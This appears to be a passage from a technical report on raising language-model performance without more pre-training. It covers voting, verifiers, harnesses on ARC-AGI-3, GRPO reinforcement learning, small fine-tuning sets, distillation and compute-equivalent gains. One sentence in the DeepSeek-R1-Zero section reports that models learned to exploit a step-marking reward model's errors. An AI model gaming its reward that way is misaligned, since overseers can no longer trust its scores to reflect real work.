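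Marking the ends of sentences is a similarly small change. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put a short marker after every sentence in a prompt's worked examples, and the models copied the pattern in their own answers. Qwen2-7B gained 7.7 points on GSM8K and 12.5 on DROP, a reading test that requires combining facts from a paragraph. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, gained 0.3 and 4.0. Scores fell slightly in two of the 16 comparisons.

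All these figures come from the team that proposed the method, and some of the baselines look weak. For example, DeepSeek-V3 started at 74.0% on MMLU, more than 12 points below the much smaller Qwen2.5-72B. Better prompts for the unmarked versions might have produced part of the gain.

### Majority voting

Voting works when a model's correct answers agree with one another more than its errors do. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and spreads its errors over twenty wrong answers at 3% each. In 64 samples, the correct answer gets about 26 votes on average and each wrong answer about two. The chance that a particular wrong answer ties with or beats the correct one is at most

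$$\left(1-\left(\sqrt{0.40}-\sqrt{0.03}\right)^2\right)^{64} \approx 2.6\times10^{-7}.$$

The limit for all twenty wrong answers together is about five in a million, so a model that usually gets this problem wrong will almost always get it right by voting.

Now suppose the model is still right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With 64 samples, the wrong answer gets about 29 votes on average and the right answer about 26. By a normal approximation, the vote is right about 33% of the time with 64 samples and about 4% of the time with 1,000. Extra samples make the vote less accurate because it more reliably picks the model's most common answer, which is wrong in this case.

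Wrong answers tend to differ from one another when many answers are possible, as in word problems with numerical solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only of problems where the model's most common answer is correct.

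Wrong answers are more likely to coincide on multiple-choice questions because there are fewer of them to choose from. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with taking a single sample, voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

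The average scores still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the improvements, though fewer than the losses, were larger in total. Agreement among the first few samples was a poor guide to which questions to put to a vote. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to agree, which hurts voting, but it also makes the model right more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using identical weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%, making a wrong answer more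 likely to win the vote. But because reasoning also improved accuracy, the share of problems answered wrong in most samples fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Across eight models on MATH-500, voting (taking the most common of eight sampled answers) added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 for those that didn't, but in both groups it removed about a quarter of the errors. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model did significantly better than a simple count.

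*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) calls voting increasingly wasteful for strong models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. The gain was at most eight problems, but it eliminated four-fifths of the remaining errors. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require evidence from several documents, 20 samples raised the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 points, or one question.

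Voting over several sampled answers can still produce a large gain for a weaker model. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), accuracy was 64.9% with voting over six varied samples and 56.2% when the model always chose its most probable next token.

### Repeated sampling with a verifier

Voting can't recover an answer that a model gives only rarely. The measure for such cases is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

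$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 100$, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. So a model that fails at a problem on nearly every attempt will probably solve it at least once in a hundred tries, but someone still has to find the correct answer among about 98 wrong ones.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Extra attempts help only with problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. If a model always solves 2% of the problems on a test and never solves the others, its average accuracy is also 2%, but its pass@100 is still 2%.

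If the task is to write a program that passes certain tests, or a proof that software can check, a successful sample is easy to identify. In other cases the verifier is usually another model, and even a low error rate can make the selected answer unreliable. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of the 100 samples above, about two correct answers and five wrong ones would pass, so a random choice among them would be right less than a third of the time. For that choice to be right 95% of the time, the verifier could accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

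Verifiers gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 large gains on mathematics problems, but an average gain can hide questions that the majority vote got right and a method got wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these "regressions" and distinguishes them from "rescues", in which a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one. A rescue is possible only if at least one of the sampled answers is correct.

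A model can check its own work without a separate verifier, but this helped only slightly in the tests in *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time*. Asking a small model to criticise and revise its solutions raised the share of correct answers from 47.2% to 50.6%. The paper also tried accepting an answer only if two different models agreed on it. This did not raise the score, but the paper recommends it as a filter when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

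### Tools

Tools can do work that language models do unreliably. A model that writes out a calculation one token at a time can make a mistake at any token, which using a calculator avoids. Such mistakes caused some of Minerva's wrong answers on MATH. Running code also gives the model feedback, such as a crash or an impossible result, that it can use in its next attempt.

Recent models build tools for themselves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, could run its own code while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote one to handle combat, another to predict the guards' patrols and a fourth to check the predictions against what it saw.

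ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The people who took the same test had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### The harness

The harness is the software that passes the model's moves to the game, returns the new screen and selects what the model sees next. It manages the model's prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls, and it matters most in long tasks, where the model makes hundreds of decisions and needs a record of what it has already tried.

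ARC-AGI-3 is such a task. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did surprisingly badly on it, and looked for the cause in the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, Sol, and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so Sol lost its early observations.

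OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on a private set of games using two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

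| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

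With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness, where its effort was set to the maximum. Using the adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Unlike voting, which uses extra computation to improve accuracy, the adapter raised the score while reducing computation, because the model no longer had to redo work it had already done.

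ARC Prize regards only the Standard result as an "apples-to-apples" figure for comparing models. For that result, every company's model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information it needs to solve the games, and has to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter instead relies on context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. A score obtained with the adapter measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's software, so comparing it with another model's Standard score would mix differences between the models and their harnesses.

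Much of the press compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely circulated comparison, which TNW's own launch coverage also used, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Of the 92.1-point gap, 54.9 points separate the two models under the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 separate Astra's best results under the two harnesses. The new model was much better by either measure, but a good part of the headline jump came from software that was already available for the old one.

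OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. This is a fair objection to treating the Standard score as the best Astra can do. It also suggests that the adapter's gain comes partly from restoring the conditions Astra was trained under, and a model whose training never relied on stored reasoning might gain much less from it.

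Other developers claim similar results with other models. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, report in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached that score in their own harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If this self-reported figure holds up, models that score 30.16% and 62.7% in the Standard harness can both nearly complete the games with the right software around them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both of its harnesses.

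## Short training runs that bring out reasoning

Developers can train a model to reason at length instead of relying on prompts or a harness, but this adds an upfront cost. In 2025, several groups found that surprisingly little training was enough. Researchers still disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use abilities it already gained in pre-training.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

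The method requires a pre-trained model, a set of problems with known answers, and a program that can check a final answer. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, sampled at random so that they differ.
2. The program gives each solution a mark of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning.
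3. It compares each mark with the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average solutions more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns the comparison into a number called the advantage. For marks $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

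Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct solution has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong solution has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so rarer successes count for more. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every mark would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

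Training reinforces every token in a correct solution equally, including any mistakes that the model later corrected. Useful habits emerge only because they appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. A model that sometimes checks its arithmetic will be right slightly more often when it does, so checking becomes more common over millions of solutions.

Two further terms keep the training stable. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a solution's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, also uses clipping, but it estimates the expected reward with another model, usually of similar size, whereas GRPO uses the group average.

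### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied this recipe to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. In each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems in mathematics, programming, science or logic, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.6% at the start of training. With majority voting, it scored 86.7%.

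The run took about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. This is about 3.8% of the GPU hours DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so the method counts as low-compute under the 10% rule. The figure does not include DeepSeek's earlier experiments with smaller models.

The 62-point rise overstates the gain over ordinary methods because it is measured from the base model, which is a weak baseline. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. Reinforcement learning produced double that score, which is still a very large improvement.

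Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, although it acknowledges that this would not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME provides better evidence because it took place after the training. DeepSeek-R1, the company's next and more polished model, solved 75% of those problems, compared with 22% for V3.

During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became frequent after about step 8,000. A higher length limit may partly explain this late change. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped.

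The recipe improved some skills but not others. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against V3's 86.1%. To fix this and R1-Zero's mixing of languages, DeepSeek built R1 with extra rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brought the total cost to $294,000. R1 followed instructions much better, but R1-Zero still scored higher on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%).

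Many researchers had expected to need a more elaborate method. One idea was to grade each step of a solution, as Lightman and colleagues had done with the verifier they trained for MATH. Another was to search through possible continuations, as DeepMind's very successful Go-playing systems had searched through possible moves. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its method, so outsiders could not tell how simple a working method might be.

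DeepSeek tried using a model to mark each step of an argument, and it also tried search. It found that the steps of a general argument are hard to define and to mark correctly, and that models learned to exploit the marking model's errors. Search was difficult because each token has an enormous number of possible continuations, and because the second model needed to judge unfinished solutions was hard to train. DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove these approaches unworkable.

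DeepSeek's work on the alternatives is good evidence that a well-informed team took them seriously, though none of this is a recorded forecast that the simple recipe would fail.

How well the recipe worked also depended on the size of the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on AIME problems and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The company saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

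Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, did improve later. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally fine-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it was released before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's reasoning. That possibility cannot be ruled out for V3-Base, since DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

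### A thousand worked solutions

Fine-tuning on worked solutions is simpler still, because the model just imitates them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out solutions, selecting the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also introduced "budget forcing", which controls how long the model reasons. A program either cuts the reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, or extends it by adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop.

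The resulting model, s1-32B, did better than o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, on competition mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) reports similar results from only 817 training examples, with scores of 57.1% on AIME problems and 94.8% on MATH.

Three ways of training versions of Qwen2.5-32B give a sense of how much the number of examples matters:

| Further training | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
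| Reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions (s1) | 50%, or 57% with budget forcing |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples made with DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |

The comparison is inexact because s1 started from a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Still, training on a thousand examples worked at least as well as a long run of reinforcement learning, and training on the much larger set added about another 15 points.

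Small differences on this test mean little. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the rise from 50% to 57% amounts to two problems. If a model attempts each problem once, its score has a standard error of up to $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points. DeepSeek saw scores vary considerably between successive versions of a model when it took one answer per problem, so it averaged 64 attempts at each problem. Averaging removes most of the sampling noise, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

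*It's Not That Simple* (2025) raises a more specific objection to budget forcing. It finds that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning comes from comparing it with reasoning that was cut short. A model does badly when it must stop early, so its score rises as the limit is relaxed, but not beyond what it could do without a limit. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because a model sometimes switched back and forth between answers.

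This objection doesn't affect the fine-tuning result. To explain that result, *LIMO* proposes that a model can show sophisticated reasoning after very few examples if it learned enough about the subject in pre-training and the examples show it how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from s1 that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained model.

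### Distillation from a stronger model

Training on the 800,000 examples in the table is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct, readable ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation.

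The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so three passes over the whole set total about 13 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the usual formula, less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU hours to make the data. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the stronger model.

Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 33.8%, well below GPT-4o's 49.9%. A small model can evidently learn to work through competition problems without acquiring a large model's broad scientific knowledge.

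### One example and random marks

If a model can already reason, training may need very little information about right answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on just one problem. The model can't learn much mathematics from one answer, but it writes many different solutions to the problem, so training can still favour some habits over others.

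*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method beyond mathematics. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and the method outperformed training on larger datasets. The results depended heavily on the choice of problem, so the effort the method requires includes finding a good one.

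More strangely, training improved one model even when its solutions were rewarded at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable marking, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If the gain from random rewards and the gain from correctness simply add up, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the rewards being correct.

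Random rewards should have no effect on average, since they are as likely to reinforce a solution as to discourage it. One explanation for the gain is that clipping tilts the updates towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing something like computer code, which works well on these problems, so doing so more often raises its score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are, without teaching it which answers are correct.

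Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The effect of random rewards also mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama or harmed it. It also found that the starting score was probably too low, because the standard conversation format greatly reduced the Qwen base models' accuracy. Some of the later improvement may have come from the models getting used to that format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which already had conventional fine-tuning, gained little.

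Memorisation can't be the whole explanation if random rewards also help other models. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found such gains outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper attributes this to the instruction prompting useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

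These studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping, so the cause remains unsettled. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's large gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence for a new training method unless someone has also tried random rewards.

Smaller gains need more caution. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three small models answer each question in turn, then trained them using the last model's answer as a guide instead of an answer key. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics tests. The 2.2-point gain was on a 500-problem test, where the standard error of a single model's score can be about that large. Averaging over three models reduces that error, and larger models improved similarly, so the effect may well be real. But a gain of this size from one model and one training run would be hard to tell from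 chance.

### A test for new abilities

Researchers can test whether training has added an ability or only drawn out a latent one by giving the original model a very large number of attempts at the problems that the trained model solves. If the original never finds a valid solution to some of them, the training has probably added an ability. If it occasionally finds one, the training has only made an existing ability more reliable.

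Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and tested models for programming and for problems with pictures. The original and trained models got the same prompts, with no worked examples to help the originals.

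The trained models were clearly better with one attempt. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of university-level science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the trained model will solve only A, while the original will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving B at least once is $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%.

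Yue and colleagues found that training made the model reliably solve many problems it had previously solved only some of the time, but also increased the number it never solved. In their own training run on 2,000 problems, the score with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to match the original's variety, did not close the gap.

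They also found that the problems a trained model could solve on the 2024 AIME were nearly a subset of those the original model could solve. The original model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, as it would to text it might have written itself, but this comparison used only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

A correct answer found after hundreds of attempts might be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the problems that the original model rarely got right. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning, and on the AIME, 5 of 6 did. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same pattern appeared on programming problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests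 by guessing.

Memorisation is harder to rule out for the Qwen results. A base model that has seen the test problems may occasionally recall an answer it could not have worked out, which would make the ability look latent when it wasn't. Results were similar for Llama and for programming problems from late 2024, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

With distillation, by contrast, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the original no matter how many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger model can teach a smaller one new ways of reasoning. This complicates the usual reading of s1, since *It's Not That Simple* describes models like s1 as distilled from models like o1. Training on a thousand of a teacher's solutions may both bring out what a model already knows and teach it something new.

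### Better sampling and longer training

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, a better way of sampling from the original model should produce much of the same gain without training. Better sampling has plenty of room to improve results. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. The original model scored 42.6 to 43.9 points higher with 256 attempts than the six trained versions did with one.

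That comparison assumes someone can always recognise the right answer among the 256. Ordinary voting does far worse. In DeepSeek's tests, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. DeepSeek points out that independent samples can't build on each other, whereas later steps in a single long solution can correct earlier mistakes. GPT-4o is not R1's base model, though, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the training.

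The main counterargument is that longer training might produce different results. Yue and colleagues tested models available in early 2025 and leave open whether larger runs would eventually surpass the original model. Their own controlled run used 2,000 problems, whereas R1-Zero's used about 200,000. R1 solved 90.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, but DeepSeek's results include no matching figure for V3-Base, so they don't show whether R1 surpassed its base model on this measure.

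*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing and ordering problems well can take a model beyond its original limits. A curriculum starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves to harder ones as the model improves. This addresses a weakness of the basic method, in which the model learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong.

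DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning with producing new ways of reasoning, but also notes that V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and training could find and reinforce the good ones.

### One success in ten thousand tries

The line between latent and new becomes blurred when the original model succeeds very rarely. Suppose it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. Its chance of at least one success depends entirely on how long the researchers keep trying:

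| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct solution |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 256 | 2.5% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A researcher who stops at 1,024 attempts will probably report that the model lacks an ability that another researcher would probably find by going on to 30,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would include a correct solution, and they chose limits that were practical to run. Any claim that an ability was latent should therefore include the number of attempts it took to find it.

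A user would notice little difference between a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that never succeeds. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems. At that length, 10,000 attempts would take about 88 million tokens, and a program would still have to identify the correct one. If training raised the success rate to one in two, the user would in practice have gained an ability.

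Training has trouble with such problems too. R1-Zero's training used each problem fewer than twice on average, with 16 attempts each time, so it had roughly a 0.3% chance of ever solving a particular problem of this kind. But if all of its roughly 200,000 problems were equally hard, the 5.3 million attempts would include about 530 correct solutions, each with an advantage of almost +3.9. Training might spread a useful habit to the other problems if those solutions shared one, but probably not if each relied on a different trick.

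Feng and colleagues describe a "coverage principle" from earlier theoretical work. Under this principle, further training can succeed if the original model has a small but non-negligible chance of producing correct solutions. What counts as negligible depends on how many attempts the developers can run. A curriculum that starts with easier problems can help. If it raises the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct solution.

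In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) took another approach to the problem. For some training examples, they showed the model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. For others, they showed it only the question, as in normal use. They report a 12.4% improvement over the original model and 2.3% over the best comparable method. Showing the answer makes useful reasoning easier to find, but it also gives the model information it did not produce itself.

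A success can also be very rare because it requires several fairly ordinary choices in a row. Suppose a solution takes ten correct decisions, and the model makes each one correctly 40% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 10,000 attempts ($0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$). If training raises its reliability at each decision to 60%, the success rate becomes 0.6%. At 80% it is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Training can therefore enable a model to solve a problem it had almost never solved before by making it more reliable at decisions it could already make.

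### How much remains and how suddenly it can appear

If training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, that model limits what training can achieve. The limit may be far above current scores, as the gap of more than 40 points suggests. In that case, once someone finds a way to draw out these abilities, developers can make large gains quickly and cheaply, and others can soon copy the method. These gains can surprise anyone who looks only at scores from a single attempt, but they should be less surprising to someone who has also measured how many problems the base model can solve in hundreds of attempts. Once developers reach the limit, further progress requires a better base model, a better teacher or a different kind of training.

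If longer training adds new abilities, the base model's limit matters less, and more gains may remain than any test of the base model can reveal. These gains are also likely to cost more, because the model has to find solutions it almost never produces, which takes many more attempts, harder problems and reliable ways of checking the answers. DeepSeek's post-training compute rose from about 4% of pre-training compute for R1-Zero to more than 10% for V3.2. Progress of this kind would normally be more gradual, but as the example of the ten decisions shows, steady improvement in each step can still produce an abrupt rise in the final score.

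An ability that one model gains through extensive training can take much less training to produce in a later model. A developer can distil the first model's solutions into a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with R1. The solutions may also spread across the web and end up in later pre-training data, as answers from OpenAI's models had before DeepSeek trained V3-Base. A researcher could then draw out the ability with a thousand examples and reasonably describe it as latent, even though an earlier developer had needed extensive training to create it.

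## Measuring a gain as equivalent training compute

Chain of thought added about 40 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, and voting added 16.7 points to Minerva's on MATH. These figures don't show that chain of thought is the better method, because a point means something different on each benchmark. A slightly better model may solve many more problems on a benchmark where most are about equally hard, but only a few more where they range from trivial to nearly impossible. Scores are also bounded, since guessing gets 25% on a four-option test and a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points.

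Training compute gives a common scale. To find the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, Davidson and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model with training compute $C$ and no enhancement. The developer should have used the compute efficiently, so that no smaller amount would reach $p$.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
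3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$, again with efficient training.
4. Divide the two amounts. The gain is $C'/C$.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a score, and a new prompt adds 7. Getting those 7 points from more training would take $10^{7/10} \approx 5$ times the compute, so the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is about 5. In general, if a tenfold increase adds $s$ points and an enhancement adds $\Delta$, the gain is $10^{\Delta/s}$.

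The result depends heavily on $s$. The same 7-point gain is equivalent to 2.2 times the training compute if a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, 25 times if it adds 5, and about 3,200 times if it adds 2. A very large compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra compute barely helps on that benchmark.

The gain can also change with the size of the model. Suppose the enhanced model improves by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute and the plain one by 10, and the enhanced model is 7 points ahead. The plain model needs 5 times as much compute to catch up, but the enhanced model would lose its lead if its compute were cut by a factor of $10^{7/15} \approx 2.9$. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that defining the gain the second way would be equally valid. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues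 (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, rather than a single number.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to fourteen enhancements of five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work, now usually called harnesses), choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They ran no experiments and took the results for each enhancement from a single paper. Such papers rarely include a plain model that performs exactly as well as the enhanced one, so they usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain model. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat one with 175 billion parameters on GSM8K. The larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than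 26-fold.

Most of the gains in the survey are above 5, and many are above 20. This selection shows how much they vary:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use (multiple of ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | 1 |
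| Verification | over 26 on GSM8K | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Data cleaning with voting (Minerva) | over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks; over 6 on two broader ones | about 10% | over 16, or over 64 in mathematics |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tasks | about 0.3% | 1 |

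The measure counts only training compute, but larger models also take more compute to run. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 uses about 26 times as much compute per token as the small model, while verification multiplies the small model's compute per answer by 200. Each verified answer therefore takes nearly eight times as much compute as an ordinary answer from the large model.

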